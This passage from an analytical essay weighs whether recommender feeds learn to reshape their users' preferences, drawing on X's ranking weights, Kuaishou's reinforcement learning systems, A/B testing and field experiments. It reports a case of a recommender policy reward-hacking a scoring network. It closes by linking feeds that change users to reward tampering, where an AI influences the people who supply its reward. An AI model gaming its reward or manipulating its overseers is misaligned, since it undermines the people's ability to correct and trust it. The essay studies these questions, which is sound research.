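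X added the weights in August 2026, when it released much more of its code, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Slashdot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of that release made with the help of an AI system, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Rare actions need large weights because their probabilities are otherwise too small to affect the total. The code also multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the user didn't follow the account that posted it.

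The table applies these weights to invented probabilities for two posts: a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative remark about politics.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the photo | Adds to score | Chance for the remark | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
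| Sum | | | 0.077 | | 0.123 |
| After the 0.75 factor | | | 0.077 | | 0.092 |

The remark ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. A large weight on replies can by itself fill a feed with quarrels, even if the recommender has learned nothing about changing people.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes a broader argument of this kind. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems that learn from behaviour favour material that provokes such reactions. Her description of recommenders as optimising "predictable behavior" resembles Russell's claim, but a network that learns to predict clicks from past records is scored on how accurately it predicts people as they were when they clicked, not on whether it made them easier to predict. Lerman also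 describes a feedback loop in which reactions to the feed become data for the next round of training. This loop could amplify a change in users, though as a side effect.

X's published formula is myopic by the definitions used so far, because it has no term for how the user will respond to other posts later. The closest term is the probability that the user will follow the post's author, since a follow affects what the user sees from then on. Facebook's ranking has also counted later effects, by including the engagement a post might get from other people if the user reshares it, but this still doesn't reward the feed for changing the user.

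### Reinforcement learning in production

Several companies have gone beyond this design. In 2018 Facebook engineers described Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform they had used for notifications. It used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward an action will eventually bring. A simpler method called a bandit credits each action only with its immediate reward, so choosing a deep Q-network suggests that the engineers wanted to account for some later rewards. But a deep Q-network can also be set to look only a very short way ahead, and the published description doesn't show whether a bandit would have done just as well.

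The following year, Google researchers described two methods they had tried on YouTube, one based on the REINFORCE algorithm and the other called SlateQ. Both can credit a recommendation with some of the engagement that follows it.

The closest published match to Russell's description comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe RLUR, a system built to raise retention, the share of users who come back. Ordinary ranking models predict the response to a video or a list of videos, but nobody knows which video brought a user back the next day. Cai, Zuo and colleagues compare this difficulty to Go, where it is hard to say how much any one move contributed to the win. RLUR learns to minimise the time between a user's leaving the app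 and opening it again, added up over many visits.

RLUR's discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so all later gaps between visits together carry 19 times the weight of the next one. For someone who opens the app five times a day, a gap two weeks from now has about 3 per cent of the next gap's weight. For someone who opens it once a day, the weight takes ten weeks to fall that far. This is long-horizon training on a real platform, because the reward depends on what people do days or weeks later.

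However, RLUR has only narrow control over what people see. Other models predict eight kinds of response to each video, including watch time, likes and comments. At each request, RLUR sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. RLUR might learn that a heavier weight on comments brings certain users back sooner. If argumentative videos were gradually making these users more interested in arguments, RLUR would be rewarded for the extra visits. But it cannot directly choose a topic, let alone carry out the planned sequence of left-wing and right-wing articles in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

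Cai and colleagues randomly assigned users either to RLUR or to the automated search that Kuaishou had used to set the weights. After 100 days, the RLUR group was opening the app 0.45 per cent more often and had 0.2 per cent more daily users. One-day retention was 0.053 per cent higher and seven-day retention was 0.063 per cent higher. These gains are small, but the researchers count a retention rise of even 0.01 per cent as statistically significant on a platform of this size.

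The difference in app openings grew steadily for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off. Cai and colleagues take the growth as a sign that training was working. A slow change in people's habits would produce a similar curve, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Kuaishou could have checked by moving both groups to the same feed on day 100 and seeing whether one group still opened the app more often.

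Reinforcement learning can also be myopic, as Kuaishou's newer system shows. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes replacing the separate stages of selecting and ranking videos with a single network that generates recommendations directly, much as a language model generates words. By June 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. During training, the network proposes 512 videos for each of a small sample of users, and a second network scores every proposal by how well it should please that user. The first network is then trained to make high-scoring proposals more likely. Adding this reward raised time spent in the app by 0.26 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.22 per cent on its Lite version, compared with OneRec without it.

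Changing the user cannot raise this reward, because the second network scores the 512 proposals before anyone has watched them, using existing data about the user. The policy can instead raise it by exploiting errors in the scoring. In one experiment, a change to the training method raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6 per cent, but raised the time people spent in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The OneRec Team attributed this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the policy had found videos that the network scored too highly.

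The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that learns from real viewing instead. It compares how long a user played a video with how long they had played earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter by this measure get a reward of +1, those the user disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. The engineers adopted this reward, which depends more directly on what viewers do, partly to avoid reward hacking.

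But each video gets credit only for its own playing time. That time is compared with the user's own history, so someone who started watching everything for longer would soon stop producing higher scores. Training without credit for future rewards can still produce far-sighted behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues found with Q-learning, though OneRec uses a different method.

### Selection by A/B test

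A feed can also come to exploit its influence on users without any planning. Engineers A/B test changes by randomly assigning some users to a new version, leaving others on the old one, and comparing the results. If a version keeps people coming back because it has changed them, it may win the test without anyone at the company knowing why.

The weights in a ranking formula give such selection many variants to choose from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* notes that platforms change them often. Mick, a user who reads X's code releases with the help of an AI system, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, with three values in between. The search that RLUR replaced at Kuaishou was an automated outer loop that used the cross-entropy method,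 which tries many settings, keeps the best and then tries new ones near them. Cai and colleagues say that companies commonly set ranking weights in this way.

This selection closely resembles the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, with two important differences. Engineers usually compare a few versions they designed themselves, so selection can only find what somebody has thought of trying. In the simulation, each network kept its own population of users throughout, so it benefited later from any change it had made in them.

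Random assignment can remove that benefit. Suppose version A slowly makes people keener on the app. The company adopts A for everyone, and six months later tests version B on a fresh random half of its users. The people A has changed are now spread evenly over both halves, so A gains nothing over B from having changed them. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping works on the same principle. The protection fails if a test keeps the same people in the same groups long enough for a version to change its users and benefit from the change before the test ends.

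Published tests vary widely in length. The OneRec Team's main test lasted a week and covered 5 per cent of traffic, as did the one in *SWIM* (2026), which evaluates a new way of choosing between lists of Kuaishou videos. Pinterest's tests in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) ran for three to four weeks on 1.5 per cent of its home-feed traffic. Another Pinterest test, in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group. Cai and colleagues followed theirs for more than 100 days.

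A week is long enough to detect very small differences if they appear at once. *SWIM* reports that time in the app rose by 0.351 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.42. But a week can be too short to detect changes that build slowly. Suppose a version of the feed alters people's habits so that their time in the app rises by 0.01 per cent each week. After a year the rise would be about 0.5 per cent, nearly as large as OneRec's gain on the main Kuaishou app. The OneRec Team treats a difference as significant once it reaches 0.1 per cent, which would take this version ten weeks. If it also reduced time in the app by 0.1 per cent in the first week, as a version that sacrificed clicks early on might, it would fail a one-week test.

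Short tests can still favour a version of the feed that slowly changes people, either by luck or because whatever changes them also engages them immediately. Angry posts might do both. A version that showed more of them could then win the test because of the immediate engagement, with the slow change as a side effect.

Companies are trying to predict longer-term effects. The Pinterest engineers who ran the three-to-four-week tests look for signals within a visit that correlate with activity over the following weeks. Their count of "successful sessions" correlates with how many days people had used the site in the past fortnight. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly. These Huawei researchers study tests in which users change as they get used to a product. They warn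 that a new version can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term while losing value because people leave. Their method uses a short test to estimate long-term effects and the value of the users who remain.

Such methods would help a company notice that its feed was driving people away. They would also make selection more sensitive to slow changes in users, including profitable ones that a week-long test now misses. Which of these a company acts on depends on what it wants from the estimate. Retention alone doesn't show whether people come back because the feed served them well or because it gave them a habit they regret.

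People can visit more often over time without their tastes changing. In the two-month Pinterest test, the new version raised clicks on posts that people had saved earlier, and the increase was larger over seven days than on the same day. The engineers had built it to bring people back to posts they had saved, so they should have expected the effect to grow even if preferences stayed the same.

### Creators learn too

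People who make posts form another outer loop, because they see which of their posts do well and make more like them. Narayanan mentions research that found US politicians becoming less civil online because uncivil posts got more attention. Advertisers discovered that pictures of earwax and toenail fungus get clicks. Very short videos continued to dominate TikTok after it lifted its limit on length, perhaps because people are more likely to watch them to the end, which the algorithm rewards.

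Kuaishou encountered the same thing when it introduced OneRec. Without extra filtering, the new system showed many more videos from content farms, which mostly recut and repost other people's material. The engineers reduced the reward for these videos once their share passed a set limit, and their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent with no loss of viewing time. X has labels for posts that fish for replies, according to Mick, and its code describes a rule that leaves predicted replies out of the score for posts with those labels. He could not confirm that the rule was in use.

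A creator can plan, unlike most ranking formulas. A commentator who expects to post for years has good reason to make his audience angrier and more loyal, even if some of the posts that do this get few clicks at first. He can read the comments, notice what moves people and adjust. If his followers then become more extreme, the feed has contributed by passing on the rewards, but the commentator worked out how to change them. This kind of influence may well matter more for politics than anything a recommender has learned by itself. It is poor evidence for Russell's warning, though, because Russell expects a machine to work out how to change people.

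### Whether the gain would be large enough

Even a feed trained for long-term results might never learn to change people's preferences, because people are hard to change. Any gain from changing them could be too small to detect amid the ordinary variation in their behaviour, and a feed may gain far more by getting better at showing people what they already like. On this view, a sufficiently advanced system would learn to shift preferences, but there is no good reason to think today's feeds have done so.

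The break-even rule from the worked example can be applied to more realistic numbers. Narayanan says that users engage with under 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok, and that people are just not that predictable. Suppose a man clicks on 1 per cent of posts about topic A and 0.5 per cent of posts about topic B, and each B post permanently raises his chance of clicking on an A post by a hundredth of its value, to 1.01 per cent. Showing him one B post instead of an A post then loses 0.005 expected clicks and gains 0.0001 on every later A post, so the feed recovers the loss after 50 A posts. A keen user may scroll past that many in one sitting.

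But if the effect halves with every ten posts, it adds only about 0.0015 clicks in total, and showing B always lowers total clicks. The objection is strongest if people return to their old tastes within hours, and weak if small effects build up over months.

With enough users, a company that knows what to look for could detect the permanent change despite the noise. An experiment over the next thousand posts would need roughly 17,000 users in each group for a good chance of detecting it. Real users also differ in how much they click, which raises the number, but Pinterest had 12 million in each group.

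A learning algorithm has a harder job than this experimenter, because it must discover which of countless possible sequences has the effect. Kuaishou's experience supports the objection. Cai and colleagues found that events outside the app, the day of the week and differences between heavy and light users all obscured the connection between recommendations and return visits. Even though RLUR was choosing only eight weights, they had to correct for these influences and add immediate engagement to the reward before it would learn efficiently.

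The other half of the objection is that a feed gains more by matching people's tastes than by changing them. Matching is certainly profitable. OneRec's final version raised time in the app by 0.54 per cent on Kuaishou and 1.24 per cent on its Lite version, and engineers who can get improvements of that size have little need for subtler methods. But a feed has to choose between matching and changing only when they require different posts, and showing a man what he already likes may change him anyway. The objection is therefore effective against the idea that a feed gives up clicks now to reshape its users for later, but not against the idea that it changes them as a by-product of matching their tastes.

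Facebook's notification system is some evidence that counting later rewards helps, because its engineers probably wouldn't have chosen a deep Q-network if they had expected no benefit from doing so. RLUR provides better evidence. When Cai and colleagues tried a basic version on simulated users built from Kuaishou's records, counting future visits reduced the average time before a user returned from 2.001 days to 1.961. They also report that a discount factor of 0.95 worked better than other values in their system. Looking ahead evidently brings people back a little sooner, which a feed can achieve by introducing them to things they would always have enjoyed, as with the long series in the first example.

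## What studies of real users have found

Link 3 of Russell's argument is that feeds have already changed the people who use them. Writers often conflate the claims that feeds change what people see, how much they engage, what they believe or feel, and how predictable they are. One can be true without the others. A user might see twice as many angry posts as before, spend ten more minutes a day on the app and dislike the other party slightly more, while his clicks became no easier to predict.

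Researchers have good evidence that feeds change what people see and how much they engage. They have found small effects on opinions and feelings in some experiments and none in others. They have hardly studied whether feeds make people more predictable, although Russell's account depends on it.

### What people see

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the latest ten from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every tweet. Among the political tweets, 62 per cent of the ranking's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological set, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38 per cent. But the ranking also showed users a larger share of political tweets from their opponents, 16 per cent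 compared with 11 per cent in the chronological set.

The users also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They preferred the ranking's tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.1 moves someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.) If the ranking had changed people to want what it showed them, they should have said they wanted it. This is only weak evidence against Russell's claim, because a feed can gain clicks by changing what people react to, regardless of what they say they want.

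*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the chronological and algorithmic feeds on X, formerly Twitter, using the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in each in the summer of 2023. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was 22 per cent in the chronological feed and 27 per cent in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed also had a higher share of conservative posts, at 17.1 per cent compared with 14.6, and a slightly higher share of liberal posts, at 33 per cent compared with 32.

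The largest experiments come from a joint project of Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual one. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the total, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent.

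The finding on untrustworthy sources is disputed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the algorithmic feed they used for comparison. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped the experiment. A considerable part of the algorithmic feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from these temporary measures.

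Their estimate is rough, because they rated whole news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more misinformation reports, and the dates of the two periods don't match exactly. The objection also applies less directly to the experiment's results on attitudes. But it means that Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic one that had unusually little misinformation, so they may have understated how Facebook's ordinary feed affects people.

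Meta went on changing the feed after the study. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to news posts fell by about 78 per cent in total while the company was deliberately showing less news. When Meta reversed the policy, average reactions per post rose from 633 to 1,193. These figures are for reactions, not views, but such large shifts close to the dates of known ranking changes leave little doubt that a company has a lot of control over what people see.

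Researchers who study YouTube from outside mostly use bots, automated accounts that watch videos and record what the site recommends next. Bots follow programmed rules, so researchers can separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's choices. The results conflict. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found filter bubbles, mostly for right-leaning viewers, and another, covering 800 political channels, that found recommendations leaned towards mainstream and neutral material. *Systematic review* notes that most YouTube audits of this kind ignored personalisation and that only two followed the recommendations of real users.

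Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) summarise the more recent audits in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In one, the average video became slightly more extreme as bots followed more recommendations. In another, bots first copied the viewing histories of real people, including viewers of extremist videos, and some then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations to these bots soon stopped reflecting the extremist history. A study of web browsing found that people often reached videos through links on other sites, and another study found that viewers of extremist channels tended to be subscribers already. Together, these findings suggest that the recommender responded to what people wanted at least as much as it steered them.

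The political direction of any bias also varies by platform. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots in six political groups, while *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the videos TikTok recommended to bots. Because both audits used bots, they can't show whether recommendations change people's views.

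### How much people engage

Algorithmic feeds hold people's attention better than chronological ones. Guess and colleagues found that users who moved to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. On X, moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off lowered the index by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

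People can engage more with a better selection of posts without their tastes changing. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, another study from the 2020 project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether tastes change. They pushed down every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, which reduced such posts from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what people saw.

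When Facebook users saw fewer like-minded posts for three months, they became more likely to respond to the ones they did see, by 0.13 standard deviations for comments and reshares and by 0.04 for clicks and likes. They also became slightly less likely to respond to each post from the other side, though they saw more of these. The opposite would have happened in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, where seeing articles on a topic always makes a user more interested in it. The like-minded posts that remained were presumably the ones Facebook's ranking rated highest, which would explain some of the rise in responses to them. Even so, nothing here suggests that people's tastes moved towards what the feed supplied.

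Russell's story also holds only if extreme material is good for business. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a version of this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted the feeds of 1,256 Americans and sent the posts to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down some users' feeds and adding more of them to other users' feeds.

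Neither change had a significant effect on visits, time on the site, likes or reshares. Political posts did get more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is evidence against the idea that hostility is especially good at drawing engagement, but it isn't decisive. Users who received extra hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in their control group, and the study was too small to tell whether this doubling was due to chance. The study also compared posts, while Russell's claim is about people, and a committed partisan may click on hostile posts much more reliably than the average user.

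### What people believe and feel

The main experiments differ greatly in length and in what they changed. In the table, "degrees" are points on a 0-to-100 scale on which people rate how warmly they feel towards the other party.

| Experiment | People | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change in polarisation |
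| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | No significant change in eight attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 on X | 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 on X | 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | 1 week | 91 per cent less exposure to hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer |
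| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | 1 week | 23 per cent more exposure to hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 on an imitation of YouTube, in four experiments | One session of 15 to 30 minutes | More one-sided or more extreme videos | No substantial change |

The two Facebook results are precise. In the chronological-feed experiment, the estimated effects on hostility to the other party and on division over issues were at most about 0.02 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their measures, which included extremity of views, feelings about the other party and belief in false claims. A third experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that this also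 left polarisation unchanged, although people knew less about the news afterwards.

The X experiments probably found effects where these did not because they changed more of the political content people saw. Political posts made up about half of the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, but under 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the total, a drop of about one post a day. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues built pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts per user per day.

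Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. Turning it on moved people's opinions to the right on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, the war in Ukraine and which issues mattered most. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back.

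They attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and kept following them whichever feed they used later. If these participants had returned to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never left it. If Facebook works the same way, switching off its algorithm in 2020 was bound to show little effect, because the algorithm had already shaped what people followed. Unmeasured differences between the people who choose each feed could also explain part of the asymmetry.

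This is the best evidence that a deployed feed has changed people's opinions. Opinions moved to the right, without a significant change in party loyalty or hostility to the other party. This differs from the change Russell describes. The feed showed more conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans, and some readers found them persuasive. A completely myopic ranking could have this effect, and so could an owner's preference. Showing that X's feed had learned to exploit its influence, in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, would require knowing what it would have recommended if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

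The same data offer limited evidence on whether such effects build up over years, because the table compares people who stayed on the chronological feed, people who spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, and people who had been using the algorithmic feed all along.

| Opinion | Stayed chronological | Seven weeks of algorithm | Algorithmic throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican priorities endorsed | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
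| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

After seven weeks, the newcomers were about as conservative on these questions as the established users. If the effect kept growing, the established users should have been much more conservative. The result fits a one-time shift that levels off within weeks better than a gradual shift that continues for years. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the groups differed from the start. Those who chose the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white.

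Piccardi and colleagues did find small changes in hostility, of 2.1 and 2.5 degrees, which they compare to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States. The margins of error are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. Surveys within the feed also recorded changes in anger of about 5 points out of 100, but these no longer appeared in the final questionnaire. That questionnaire came one day after the week ended, so nobody knows whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted a month. By the break-even rule, a feed gains little from producing an effect that fades quickly.

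Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and let people choose five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each one, the site offered four more. For some viewers, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, two took each side. The more one-sided recommendations changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. In another experiment, the researchers showed people sequences of videos that either became steadily more extreme or did not, and again found little effect on opinions. The first video did affect moderates' opinions, so the measurements could detect persuasion.

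In 2018, researchers had people give up Facebook for a month, and their political polarisation fell by about 0.16 standard deviations. This is a larger effect than any the feed experiments found on Facebook, but it comes from removing the whole site, including its friends, groups and arguments. A Facebook with a chronological feed might polarise people just as much.

### Whether people have become more predictable

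None of these experiments measured how predictable users' clicks were, so none tested Russell's claim that people with more extreme views click more predictably.

Research on predictability in recommenders mostly has another purpose, which is to work out how accurate a recommender could ever be. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says that "only a tiny amount of work" exists even on that. The usual starting point is entropy, a measure of how spread out someone's choices are. It is zero for a person who always chooses the same thing, and 1 bit for one who splits his choices evenly and unpredictably between two. From the entropy S and the number of options N, one can calculate a ceiling Π, the share of choices that the best possible predictor would get right:

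S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1)

For a user choosing among 100 kinds of video, an entropy of 2 bits gives a predictability ceiling of about 81 per cent. If the user's entropy fell to 1 bit after a year on the app, the ceiling would rise to about 91 per cent. Researchers could use this measure to follow people over time. However, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the traditional method systematically overestimates the ceiling for recommenders, which may have hundreds of millions of items.

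The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper company. In *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018) followed 1,037 people who had subscribed to its online service in May 2017. They grouped articles into topics by shared readership, then calculated the entropy of each person's reading in early June and again in early to mid-July. The average fell from 0.718 to 0.619, a statistically significant drop. On average, then, these readers narrowed their range of topics in about five weeks, though about a third widened it.

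This drop can't be attributed to a recommender, because Sonoda and colleagues describe the data as showing behaviour before recommendation, though they also say they believe that ranking systems play some part. New subscribers may look around at first and then settle on what they like. The method could also have produced some of the drop, because recent articles had had less time to collect readers, and fewer of them ended up in any topic. Nor are people who read narrowly necessarily predictable. Someone who reads only about *shogi*, a Japanese board game, may still open half of the *shogi* articles he sees and ignore the other half, in a way that no one could forecast.

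Some evidence suggests that recommendations may slow the narrowing of people's choices. Sonoda and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens, where people's choices became less varied over time, but only slightly among those who took the site's recommendations. In their own simulation of news readers, recommending what similar people had read slowed the narrowing compared with no recommendations. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* cites research on shoppers who were hard to predict in the short run and much easier in the long run. But that research measured the regularity of people's visits to merchants over a long period, not whether software made the visits more regular.

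Longer studies tend to be simulations. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) criticizes most earlier work on filter bubbles as short-term and static, and models readers over many rounds of recommendation. It uses 40,000 real articles but simulated readers, so its results depend on assumptions about how people change.

A platform could test directly whether its feed makes users more predictable. It could keep one random group of users on a chronological feed for a year and another on the normal feed, then show both groups the same random selection of posts for a week. Engineers would train a new click predictor for each group on equal amounts of data from that week. If the predictor for the normal-feed group did better, after allowing for any difference in how often the groups clicked, the feed would have made its users more predictable. Both groups need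 to see the same posts because a feed that shows people only their favourite topics makes their clicks easier to predict without changing them. Engineers would need new predictors because a company's existing one improves as it collects more data, even if users don't change.

Russell's 2019 passage therefore states this claim much more confidently than the evidence supports. The evidence doesn't refute the claim either, because hardly any studies have tested it.

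### The sceptics and their critics

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the widely read arguments that feeds are addictive or trap people in filter bubbles and found them unconvincing. A podcast interview with Tristan Harris particularly annoyed him. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has bad effects despite having no recommender, which suggests that recommenders may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as though this supported his case. Shah also rejected the argument that companies proved their critics right by changing their products, because public anger would have pushed them to make changes whether or not the problem was serious.

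Shah himself was agnostic. He thought armchair theories about a technology with billions of users were barely better than guesses, and that even mediocre data should override them. When a commenter objected that companies have every incentive to train reinforcement learning systems to maximise time on their platforms, Shah replied that this was a good reason to raise the hypothesis but not to believe it, and that the data he had seen seemed unfavourable to it. He also distrusted agreement among specialists, since he suspected that many of them had entered the field because of the bad arguments.

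In a post urging people who want to do the most good to work on recommenders, Vendrov and Nixon called the software extremely addictive and listed political radicalisation among its side effects. In October 2021 they added a note that, as Shah had pointed out, the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument that making recommenders serve users' values would be good practice for aligning more powerful AI.

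Most of the large experiments came later, and they support Shah on polarisation, at least on Facebook. They offer less support for the view that feeds have no effect on opinions at all.

Critics of the experiments have three main replies. One is that a few weeks or months is too short. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* finds it unsurprising that people's reported attitudes changed little in that time. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design cannot capture effects that accumulate over years, and call for longer experiments and studies of new users. They did check whether their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook, and found no sign that they did. In PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers on the X experiment calls its effects small but stresses that they appeared after only seven weeks,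 while people have used such feeds for years. That is a fair point, but one cannot estimate the effect of years of use by simply multiplying the seven-week effect. At 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, opinions would move by almost 0.9 standard deviations in a year, and the established users on X show no trace of a shift that large.

Another reply is that changing one person's feed doesn't change anyone else's. In the 2020 experiments, as Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If ranking has led politicians and commentators to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, so both groups in the experiment see them. This is hard to test with any experiment on individuals. Researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities, such as all the users in some cities but not in others, and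 compare the communities.

The last reply is that companies control the evidence. Michael Wagner, a professor the 2020 project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous and transparent but also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Although Meta could not block the results, it could change the feed in the middle of an experiment without telling the public exactly what it had done or when. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, adds that nobody can repeat the studies, because the platforms of 2020 no longer exist. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the year after the experiment.

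Experiments on a platform's own features generally require the company's cooperation, which is rare, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Some researchers have managed without it. Gauthier and colleagues needed no help from X because the site let users choose between the two feeds. Piccardi and colleagues used their own browser extension, which worked only for people willing to install it and to read X in a web browser. Some access has been shrinking. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less transparent, and that Facebook's last update to the data set they used was in 2022.

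They had some hope that the European Union's Digital Services Act could allow independent audits of large platforms if governments enforced it properly. So far, none of the experiments most relevant to link 3 has relied on the Act. Meta and Nikkei chose to share the data for theirs, and the other researchers collected their own. A platform's logs show only what people saw and did, so access to them could not by itself separate a feed's influence from people's own changing tastes. Records of the companies' long A/B tests would be more useful because those tests already assigned users at random. Kuaishou, for example, compared two feeds for more than 100 days. If its engineers released the data or ran the analysis themselves, the comparison could show whether users' responses became easier to predict under one of the feeds.

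## Whether changing a user counts as reward tampering

Link 4 of Russell's argument is that advanced AI will change its overseers as feeds have allegedly changed their users. AI safety researchers study a closely related problem called reward tampering, in which a system improperly influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the intended task. Researchers disagree about whether a feed that changes its users is tampering with its reward. If it is, feeds may be an early case of a problem that researchers expect to grow as AI becomes more capable.

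### Rocks, diamonds and two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the process that produces a reward into parts. Cameras, sensors or records supply information about the world, and a reward function, usually a computer program, turns that information into a number. Because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, engineers often train them on human feedback and update them as more arrives.

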